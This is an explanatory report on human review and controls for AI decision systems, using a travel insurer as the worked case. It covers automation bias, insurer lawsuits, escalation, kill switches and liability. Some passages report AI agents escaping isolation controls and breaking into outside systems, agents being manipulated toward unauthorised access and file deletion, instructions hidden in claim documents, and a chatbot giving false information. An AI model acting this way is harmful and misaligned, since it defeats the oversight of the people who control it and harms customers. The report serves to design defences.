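Explanations have not reliably fixed this. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they had advice from a systematically biased model, and was still 9 points below the original level when images showed what the model had relied on. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when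 they make the output easy to check. For the insurer, a link to the page of the traveller's letter that mentions her husband would probably help more than a paragraph of the model's reasoning.

Language models have produced similar results in professional work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Some received error-free advice from ChatGPT, while the rest received advice with mistakes that the researchers had planted in three of six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial was small, but it suggests that training alone is not enough to ensure that reviewers catch a system's mistakes.

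*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested consultants on a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong unless the user carefully compared a spreadsheet with interview notes. Consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for those with AI.

These experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good system would give, and some participants had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and tended to rush. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own job. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, AI advice improved performance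 overall, and pathologists abandoned a correct first assessment for wrong advice in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure had no detectable effect on how often this happened, but there were too few such cases to rule one out.

Professional background may help outside medicine as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. The West Point group followed incorrect AI advice significantly less often on easy identification tasks. Neither experience with AI nor beliefs about it made a significant difference.

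None of this guarantees that an insurer's handlers will be careful. A handler who has to clear 80 proposals a day may behave more like a hurried online worker than a pathologist in a study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The insurer should therefore make rejecting a proposal no harder than accepting it.

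### When does review improve decisions?

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a system that was right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that 90% of the judges it studied were less accurate than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information it didn't have.

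Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

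Doctors add less when they have only the information the model has. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials that used written cases to test language models in diagnosis and treatment. In a trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues (2024), those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who used conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Many doctors with access evidently ignored good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. In a second trial, of 92 doctors making treatment decisions, those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case, but they did no better than GPT-4 alone.

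The third trial, published in 2026 by Everett and colleagues, compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who formed their own opinion first. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. In a clinic, doctors can also examine the patient and ask more questions, so these trials probably understate what doctors would add.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The insurer should therefore expect less from routine review as its model becomes more accurate.

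One success is a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025). AI scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas, and one or two radiologists then made the decision. This arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The radiologists could quickly check a marked area against the image, and they were already responsible for finding the cancer.

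### What would review achieve at the insurer?

Suppose the model wrongly decides 2% of the insurer's 40,000 claims a year, or 800 claims. If reviewers catch 60% of these mistakes, they correct 480 and leave 320. At five minutes a claim, reviewing all 40,000 takes about 3,300 hours, or two people working full-time. At €40 an hour, this costs roughly €133,000, or about €280 for each mistake caught. That looks worthwhile if a wrong payment costs €400 and a wrong refusal €1,000.

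This calculation assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. They see 39,200 correct decisions, so even a low rate of wrong overrides would add many errors.

| Correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change | New mistakes | Mistakes left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 320 |
| 1% | 392 | 712 |
| 2% | 784 | 1,104 |

Without review there would have been 800. In general, if e is the model's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct decisions they wrongly change, review reduces the number of mistakes only when:

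e × d > (1 − e) × f

If a system gets 2% of its decisions wrong and a human reviewer catches 60% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly overturns less than about 1.2% of the correct decisions. If the model improves so that only 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, and the reviewer still catches 60% of the errors, that limit falls to about 0.3%. Few organisations know how often their reviewers overturn correct decisions.

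The catch rate may also fall as the model improves, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for objects in pictures that imitated airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The insurer's reviewers would see one mistake in 50 proposals. A good model can also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help in assessing job applicants. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with a weaker one.

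If the insurer has 3,300 hours to spend, five minutes on every claim is probably a poor use of them. The insurer refuses about 4,000 claims a year, and the same hours would allow 50 minutes for each of those. A handler could decide each one properly in the usual 15 minutes and still have most of the time left.

### The disputed denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

American health insurers say that people make the final decisions to deny cover, but patients suing two of the largest insurers allege that these reviewers merely approved software's decisions. Neither case has established whether the allegation is true.

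#### Cigna

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to documents and former officials, the company's system let doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

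The process, called PxDx, compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. In its reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied breaking the law. It said it used PxDx to help pay for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The company has also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone receiving care, although it can leave patients with the bill.

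Cigna may be right that PxDx is simple. A simple code-matching rule can be a sensible way to settle cheap claims, and Medicare uses similar rules openly. But if ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctor didn't have time to read the file, and the doctor's approval gave patients almost no protection beyond the rule itself. An insurer that trusts such a rule should defend it as an automated decision where the law allows one, and pay for a proper review where the law requires a doctor.

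The court dismissed several claims in 2025 and let others continue. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of a class of patients, and that written arguments on that request continue until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

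#### UnitedHealth

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. The complaint, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to end cover too early and overrode patients' own doctors. The lead case is that of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. After the insurer stopped paying, he spent about $150,000 on a year of care before he died, according to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*.

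The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is the share of challenged denials that the company reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the denials that nobody challenged. NaviHealth, the subsidiary that makes the tool, told CBS News that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and is not used to decide coverage. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), UnitedHealthcare maintains that medical directors make those decisions.

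The allegations about incentives matter as much as the error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the tool predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is accurate, they had formal authority to depart from the tool's predictions but a strong reason not to use it. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote that the panel's earlier inquiry into three insurers had found ways in which employees may have been pressed to follow machine recommendations.

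In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers studied denied 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Among appealed denials issued by naviHealth, they reversed 97%.

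Out of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed about 180 and won about 171 of the appeals. We don't know how many of the other 820 denials were wrong. According to Healthcare Dive, the inspector general acknowledged that it's impossible to tell from the data which denials were inappropriate, and an insurers' association replied that many result from errors in doctors' paperwork. The report also doesn't specify how many denials involved AI, and it counts refused admissions, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about stays that ended early. Still, if 95% of a reviewer's appealed denials are overturned, patients aren't getting the same review the first time as they get on appeal. An insurer with such a figure should take a random sample of its unappealed denials and decide them again.

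In February 2025 the judge ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims against UnitedHealth, but allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. Those two claims rest on plan documents that promised clinical staff and physicians would make decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. An organisation that promises human review can therefore expose itself to a lawsuit.

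In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents about nH Predict. A later order gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. UnitedHealth has also tried to add a defence based on the rule that courts should not revisit prices approved by a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) opposes this as more than a year late. By October the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

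### Can organisations make review work better?

An organisation can plant mistakes to measure what share its reviewers catch. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The insurer could plant 100 wrong proposals over three months, and block them from taking effect if a handler approves them. Suppose the handlers catch 60 of these, along with 120 genuine mistakes. If they catch the same share of both, the model made about 200 genuine mistakes and 80 got through. With only 100 planted mistakes, the true catch rate could be from 50% to 69%, so the handlers could have missed between about 54 and 120 genuine mistakes. The planted mistakes should copy ones the model has made, because invented ones may be too easy to spot.

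Planting errors also gives handlers something to find, which may keep them alert. The insurer should tell handlers about the practice, and managers should use the results to change workloads or training before using them to judge individuals. Otherwise handlers may start to overrule the model whenever they are unsure, even when it is right.

The insurer can also have handlers decide before they see the model's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar methods on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with AI help. The methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. If handlers worked out every claim independently, each claim would still take the full 15 minutes and the insurer would save nothing, so it would have to limit this method to refusals or a random share of claims.

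People can also become attached to their own first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their initial assessment, whether or not the advice was right. When a handler's answer differs from the model's, a second handler could settle the claim without knowing which answer came from the model.

Tracking overrides takes less work, because the software can record them automatically. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms investigate people who approve an agent's recommendations every time, and people who overrule it so often that something must be wrong. At the insurer, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors would overrule about 1.2% of proposals. The chance that she would approve 400 in a row is under 1%, so a week in which she does is a reason to check how long she spent on each file. But a reviewer who overrules proposals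 at random could have the same override rate, so the insurer also has to check whether the overrides were right. That check would also reveal the few reviewers who, like the best bail judges, reliably improve on the system.

Some organisations may do better to review fewer cases more thoroughly. If experienced handlers decided a random 5% of claims from scratch, they would review 2,000 claims a year, which would take 500 hours. At a 2% error rate, they would find about 40 mistakes, might spot a common cause, and could estimate the true rate at between 1.4% and 2.7%. A sample doesn't help a claimant outside it unless it reveals a pattern that affects her claim, so it can't replace a person's decision on a serious refusal.

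#### A second AI system as checker

A second model can check every claim in seconds, without the boredom that affects human reviewers. Suppose two models each decide whether to pay a claim, each gets 2% of claims wrong, and a human handler decides the claims on which they disagree. The benefit of the second model depends on how often both make the same mistake.

| | Errors are independent | Half of each model's errors are shared |
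|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the models disagree | about 1,570 | 800 |
| Wrong decisions on which both agree | 16 | 400 |

The models disagree less often in the right-hand column, which makes the system look more reliable, but 25 times as many mistakes get past both of them. Models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Toloka also found that different models made the same stable errors on business tasks.

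A checker that reads the first model's reasoning may defer to it, much as a person would. *Trusting the Tool* examines a related question, whether a language model that audits software relies too much on another tool's assurance that the code is safe. It also tests remedies first used with people, including making the model commit to a view before it sees the tool's result. The insurer's second model should likewise receive the original documents without the first model's answer. The same forged receipt could still mislead it, as could any instructions to the models that a claimant had hidden in the receipt.

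The insurer can measure the overlap by running both models on files whose correct outcomes it already knows and counting the shared mistakes. It can also choose checks that fail in different ways. Ordinary software can confirm that the policy was in force, that the receipts add up to the amount claimed and that nobody has submitted the same receipt before. These checks can't establish whether a camera was unattended, but a persuasive letter won't change their result.

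## How are limits, escalation and shutdown organised?

Human reviewers miss many mistakes, so an organisation also needs controls that work when nobody has noticed anything wrong. It must write down what the system may do, have other software enforce those limits, decide in advance which cases go to a person, and keep a tested way to stop the system and carry on without it. The most detailed published designs of such controls for AI agents come from banks and financial regulators. They describe what firms are building or ought to build, but contain almost no results.

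### The mandate and its limits

A mandate is a written statement of which decisions a system may take. The travel insurer's mandate might allow the model to pay claims for lost bags and delays in full, up to €1,000, under two named policy wordings. It might forbid the model to refuse a claim, pay only part of one, change a customer's bank details or decide any claim that mentions illness. It should also name the person who may change these limits. Otherwise an engineer could raise the cap to clear a backlog without the risk team knowing.

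Canada's federal government bases a system's authority on the harm it could do. Under its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), departments rate each system from Level I, for brief and easily reversed effects, to Level IV, for irreversible ones. Systems at the lower two levels may decide alone, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The immigration department's software for sorting visitor visa applications can find a routine applicant eligible, but it can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. After the software finds an applicant eligible, an officer still checks for problems such as a criminal record.

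A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total. If a fault made the insurer's system pay the same €900 claim a thousand times, each payment would be under the €1,000 cap, but the total would be €900,000. The insurer also needs a daily limit. At an average of €400 a claim, it pays at most about €64,000 on a normal day, so a limit of €100,000 would stop such a fault and rarely interrupt ordinary work. A slower fault could still waste €36,000 a day without reaching the limit, and the finance team would have to find it by matching payments to claims.

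Value limits also encourage people to split claims. If a handler has to approve anything above €200, a fraudster can submit three claims of €190 each. The software should therefore add up payments by policy, claimant and bank account before it applies the limit.

In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested that one person, or two acting together, approve an agent's transactions above a set value. It also suggested giving agents no access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the transaction. At the insurer, the second measure would bring back a human step for all 160 claims a day. For small claims, a separate payment program with its own checks would be a reasonable substitute for that person.

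### Access, identity and records

An agent can do harm outside the decisions it is authorised to make. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the Board's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Under the security principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access that its task requires. A claims agent needs to read the claim, the policy and the flight data, but it doesn't need to search other customers' files or delete anything.

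BNY, a large American bank, already restricted its AI agents' access to company information in 2025. One agent finds security weaknesses and writes fixes, which a human manager has to approve, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*.

#### The July breach and the banks' response

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, so the breach is weak evidence of how an ordinary claims agent would behave. But it showed that a capable agent may not stay inside a boundary just because its developers intended it to.

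Several large and mid-sized American banks have since tightened the controls on their own agents, Reuters reported on 23 November 2026 in a story carried by the Hindustan Times. The banks are:

- separating agents from critical systems and keeping test environments apart from daily operations,
- limiting how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do,
- restricting its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems, and
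- keeping passwords and activity records out of its reach.

The story relies on unnamed sources, and some of the details came from only one of them. The sources said no such incident had affected a bank. According to cash.ch's *Insider*, a German version of the story, many banks already had limits like these before July and have tightened them since.

One source concluded from the breach that written instructions alone may not prevent an agent from taking unwanted actions. The insurer's mandate therefore needs software to enforce it. When the agent asks to pay €640, the payment program can check that the claim is open and unpaid, the bank account belongs to the policyholder and the daily total is within its limit. An instruction hidden in a receipt might alter the model's request, but it wouldn't affect these checks because the payment program never reads the receipt.

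JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, recommends similar checks for riskier agents. It argues that tests before launch may not be enough, because an agent chooses some of its actions only while running. Other software should therefore check each action just before it takes effect, without assuming that a request is legitimate because it came from a user, a document or another agent. The bank is still building this framework and reports no results. It acknowledges that many of the practices are new and that firms have not adopted them uniformly.

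#### Identity and logs

The agent should have its own account. If it uses a handler's password, payments she never saw will be recorded as hers, and the insurer can't cut the agent off without locking her out too. According to Reuters, banks are studying how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials.

For each claim, the log should record which systems and data the agent used, what it did and whether a person approved the action. The Financial Stability Board would also include the agent's reasoning at each decision point and the agent's own assessment of whether it had succeeded. JPMorgan Chase would include who gave the agent its authority and how that authority passed to any other agents it used.

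To prevent tampering, the software can immediately copy each entry to a separate system where the agent can't change or delete it. Each entry can also contain a code calculated from the previous one, so altering an entry later breaks the sequence. These precautions protect the record of what the agent did, but they don't ensure that the agent's explanation for its actions is true.

#### Are agents like employees?

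One of Reuters's sources said that banks were treating agents more like employees, with defined permissions and limits. In June, the Financial Stability Board had similarly advised firms to adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase objected that firms should focus on tracing an agent's actions and holding someone accountable for them. According to CNA, the Board dropped the phrase in October and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

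Comparing a new agent to a new clerk is useful for setting access rights, since both should receive only the access they need, but it is misleading as a guide to behaviour. A clerk asked to reduce the number of open claims knows that she shouldn't close them unread, but an agent might do exactly that. An agent can also change faster than a clerk. PYMNTS quotes the Board's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The insurer should therefore require fresh approval when it changes an agent's tools or prompts.

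### Which cases go to a person?

An escalation trigger is a preset condition under which the system passes a case to a person. The insurer might use seven kinds.

| Trigger | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Payments to one bank account exceed €500 in a month | Fraudsters learn the limit and stay below it |
| Low confidence | The model's confidence score is below a set threshold | The model is wrong but confident |
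| Novelty | A claim falls under a policy wording that was not in the tests | A new kind of fraud imitates ordinary claims |
| Vulnerable customer | A letter mentions a bereavement, debt or difficulty reading | Many people don't mention their difficulties |
| Complaint | A claimant disputes the result or asks for a person | It comes after the decision, and many people give up without complaining |
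| Policy conflict | The policy excludes a loss that the sales brochure appears to cover | The model follows one text and overlooks the other |
| Unusual behaviour | The agent opens 50 customers' files to settle one claim | Slow misuse looks normal, and staff ignore frequent false alarms |

Ordinary software can check the size of a payment, the policy wording and the number of files the agent opens. Recognising a vulnerable customer or a conflict between two texts usually depends on how the model reads the documents. If the model misreads them, it may both decide the claim wrongly and fail to escalate it. A simple search for words such as "funeral" and "debt" in each language would catch some of the cases the model misses. So would a button on the claim form that lets the claimant ask for a person without giving a reason.

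Complaints are hard to recognise because people don't always use the word. A polite claimant may write only "I was surprised by your letter". The handler who receives a complaint should also look for similar claims, in case the model has made the same mistake in them.

Detecting unusual behaviour requires a definition of normal behaviour. The Financial Stability Board recommends watching for agents that query more databases or customer records than a task requires. It accepts that software may have to do much of this monitoring, but says that people remain accountable. The Board wants monitoring of a system, like testing, to be independent of its developers.

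#### What the Board changed in October

The Board's June draft already recommended human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope. Its reason, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), was that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". Staff may not know that an agent has departed from the firm's intentions, or may be unable to intervene in time. In October, the Board added the risk-based triggers and called more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses.

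A clear trigger is easier to test than a general duty to escalate risky cases. To test a €500 limit, an auditor can submit a claim for €501 and see whether the system stops, whereas two reasonable people could disagree about whether the claim is "high-risk". Choosing the triggers is difficult. JPMorgan Chase suggests considering an action's consequences, whether anyone can reverse it, how sensitive it is and whom it affects outside the firm. The firm would then forbid some actions and require a person's approval or extra controls for others.

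#### A hospital example

Hospital laboratories have used a similar design for decades. Many release routine blood test results to doctors without a technologist approving each one, a practice known as autoverification. For a potassium test, the software typically checks that:

1. the analyser has passed its latest quality control,
2. the sample shows no sign of damage that would distort the result,
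3. the result falls within set limits, and
4. it hasn't changed implausibly since the patient's previous test.

The software releases the result if it passes every check and otherwise holds it for a technologist. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, expects the laboratory director to approve the procedure, staff to test the rules, and the laboratory to be able to suspend automatic release quickly.

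These triggers can fail too. Comparing a result with the patient's previous one may reveal that someone has swapped two samples, but not if both patients have similar potassium levels. Still, these triggers are more dependable than ones that rely on a language model, because their rules are fixed and their inputs are mostly numbers.

The insurer could copy the quality control step. Every morning, before paying any claims, the model could decide 20 old claims that it has always decided correctly. If it got any wrong, the software would hold the day's payments until someone had investigated. This daily check would catch a supplier's unannounced update sooner than a weekly test.

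### What happens when the queue grows?

If the triggers send 10% of claims to people, handlers receive 4,000 a year, or 16 per working day. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 330 hours a year. Five minutes is enough to settle a single doubt, such as whether the amount on a blurred receipt is €80 or €30. If the handler has to decide the whole claim in the usual 15 minutes, the total rises to 1,000 hours.

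The share of claims escalated is easy to underestimate because each trigger adds to it. If each of the seven triggers catches 3% of claims, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.97⁷, or 19%, of claims will set off at least one. That is about 7,700 claims a year. Many of these escalations will be unnecessary. In Utah's prescription pilot, doctors found that almost a third of escalations were unnecessary.

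A queue also needs spare capacity. In the simplest standard model, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(c − a) working days, where c is the number of cases staff can handle in a day and a is the number that arrive. If staff can handle 20 cases a day, the average is a quarter of a day when 16 arrive, a full day when 19 arrive and five days when 19.8 arrive. The queue needs spare capacity to absorb a busy week, even though a manager who sees staff idle for a fifth of their time may want to cut it.

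A sudden rise in escalations is worse. An airline's collapse, for example, might double the number of claims and triple the share that the novelty trigger and others escalate, because many of the claims would be unlike those in the tests.

| | Normal day | Escalated share triples | Claims double as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Share escalated | 10% | 30% | 30% |
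| Cases for handlers | 16 | 48 | 96 |
| Handlers' time at five minutes each | 1 hour 20 minutes | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Backlog after ten working days, if staff can handle 20 a day | None | 280 | 760 |

When escalations return to normal, staff can clear only four old cases a day. The backlog of 280 would take 70 working days to clear, and the backlog of 760 would take 190, or about nine months. The insurer could avoid this by moving staff to the queue in the first few days, so it should arrange in advance who would move and at what queue length.

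Any change to a trigger should need the same approval during a surge as on a quiet day. Managers under pressure may want to loosen the triggers to shorten the queue, but the model would then decide the cases that the insurer thought it shouldn't, at a time when claims look least like those it was tested on.

The insurer also has to decide what happens to an escalated case that nobody reviews in time. If the software refuses a claim after 30 days without an answer, the claim has been refused without human review. If the software pays automatically, a fraudster has a reason to trigger an escalation and wait. The safest rule is to leave the claim open, tell the claimant when to expect an answer and alert a manager. Handlers should take urgent cases first, such as a traveller who has borrowed to pay for a replacement flight, rather than working strictly by date.

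### Widening and reversing autonomy

In 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, described AI as progressing from informing human decisions to assisting people and then to acting on their behalf. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he wanted banks to have proper controls and clear accountability "before opening a gate" to the next phase.

The insurer's committee could attach a condition for going back to each stage of its approval.

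| Stage | What the model does | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Records a decision on each claim while handlers decide | Serious errors that the team can't explain send it back to development |
| Approval of every case | Proposes payments that handlers confirm | Handlers correctly reject more than 5% of proposals in a week |
| Sampling | Pays claims up to €200, while handlers re-decide 40 each week | Three or more wrong payments in a week's sample |
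| Wider limits | Pays claims up to €1,000, with the same sample | The same result, an unexplained rise in complaints, or a change of model |

During parallel running, an agent with tools for writing to airlines or issuing payments needs dummy versions of those tools, so that its actions have no effect outside the test. The July breach happened during tests, so the insurer shouldn't treat a test environment as safe just because no customers use it. Parallel running also can't show how claimants will behave once the model's decisions take effect, because fraudsters have no reason to probe a model whose decisions don't lead to payments.

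When handlers must approve every case, the insurer learns how often they disagree with the model, though automation bias will cause them to miss some of the model's mistakes. In the sampling stage, handlers should decide the sampled claims without seeing the model's answer.

The number of errors that reverses a stage should be high enough to avoid frequent false alarms but low enough to detect problems quickly. Suppose the insurer accepts a wrong payment rate of 2%. With 40 sampled claims a week, chance alone would produce three or more errors in about 4.6% of weeks, or roughly twice a year. If the true rate rose to 8%, there would be a 63% chance of finding three or more errors in the first week's sample, and a 95% chance of at least one such sample within three weeks. At 120 automatic payments a day, the insurer would make about 110 more wrong payments than usual over those three weeks.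 A larger sample would detect the problem sooner but take more of the handlers' time.

The Financial Stability Board suggests more testing and closer monitoring when results raise mild concerns, and narrower use or more intensive human oversight for some other concerns. After a poor result, a firm may have to rebuild or retire the system. The Board also prefers that firms set their thresholds before they see the results.

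Returning a system to an earlier stage should be easier than advancing it to the next. The software can lower the limit from €1,000 to €200 as soon as the third error appears, but only the committee should be able to raise it again. If lowering it also required a meeting, the model would keep paying claims of up to €1,000 until the committee met, and the claims department would have time to argue that the errors were a coincidence.

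### Stopping the system

The Financial Stability Board describes kill switches that range from complete shutdown to a gradual handover from autonomous to human operation. If the flight database fails, for example, the insurer can hold claims for delays and keep paying those for lost bags. JPMorgan Chase wants firms to consider whether an agent can recognise such faults, avoid endless retries, and pause or hand the work to a person. The insurer would have to test whether its agent does this, because a badly designed one might treat "no record found" as proof that there was no flight.

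For a full shutdown, the insurer needs a fixed order of steps:

1. Block the agent's payment credentials, so that no more money leaves.
2. Stop it from taking new claims, and end any processes it has started on other systems.
3. Hold payments and letters that it has prepared but not yet sent.
4. Pass unfinished claims to handlers, with a note of how far the agent got.
5. Save the logs before anyone repairs or restarts the system.

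The easiest step to forget is ending the processes an agent has started, which can continue after the agent has stopped. Reuters reports that banks are reviewing whether their kill switches can identify these processes. Stephen T, an individual respondent to the Board's consultation, proposed that firms with high-risk agents set a maximum time between deciding to stop an agent and fully deactivating it, then test whether they can meet it. This is a good test because a cancelled password may keep working for hours in a system the agent has already entered.

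The insurer can also give itself more time to catch faults by delaying payments. If the payment program collects the day's approved payments and sends them at five o'clock, a supervisor who notices a fault at three can cancel them all. Claimants wait a few hours longer, which matters little to people who used to wait a week.

The supervisor on duty should be able to stop the system without asking a manager, and should not be penalised for a false alarm. A half-hour pause delays about ten claims. If she has to justify every pause to the head of claims, she will probably wait until she is certain something is wrong, and many more payments may have gone out by then.

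After a shutdown, people have to take over the work. If the insurer has kept only two full-time handlers, they can decide 64 claims a day at 15 minutes per claim. Another 96 will go undecided each day, leaving a backlog of 960 after ten working days. The insurer could train staff from its home insurance department to help, or pay an outside claims firm to be on standby. Either option will cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so the approval sum should include that cost.

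One of Reuters's sources said banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. The insurer could test its own backup process by switching the model off for one ordinary day each quarter, without warning the handlers. It would learn how long the shutdown takes, whether the borrowed staff can still use the claims system, and how many claims are still undecided at the end of the day.

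## Who answers when the system is wrong?

Suppose the travel insurer's model misreads a policy clause and wrongly refuses 800 claims in a year. This raises four questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others.

| Question | Likely answer at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Who compensates the claimants? | The insurer, because its policies promise to pay valid claims |
| Who is answerable to the regulator? | The insurer, and in some countries a senior manager as well |
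| Who is responsible inside the organisation? | The named owner of the system, if she had the power to prevent the mistake |
| Who bears the final cost? | Mostly the insurer, but also any claimant who never complains |

A supplier's promise to reimburse the insurer, for example, makes no difference to what a claimant can demand.

### What courts have decided

A wrongly refused claimant has a fairly simple case in contract law. If the policy covers her loss, the insurer owes her the money, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or explain how the model works. In England she can also seek damages for losses, such as interest on a loan, caused by an unreasonable delay in payment. The insurer has a defence against these damages if it had reasonable grounds for disputing the claim, but it is unclear whether a model's misreading would count.

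Companies have tried to blame their chatbots for false statements, mostly without success. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, and it refused Moffatt a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

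Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, a phrase that news reports often attribute to the airline. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline defended itself poorly, neither explaining how the chatbot worked nor submitting the contract terms it relied on.

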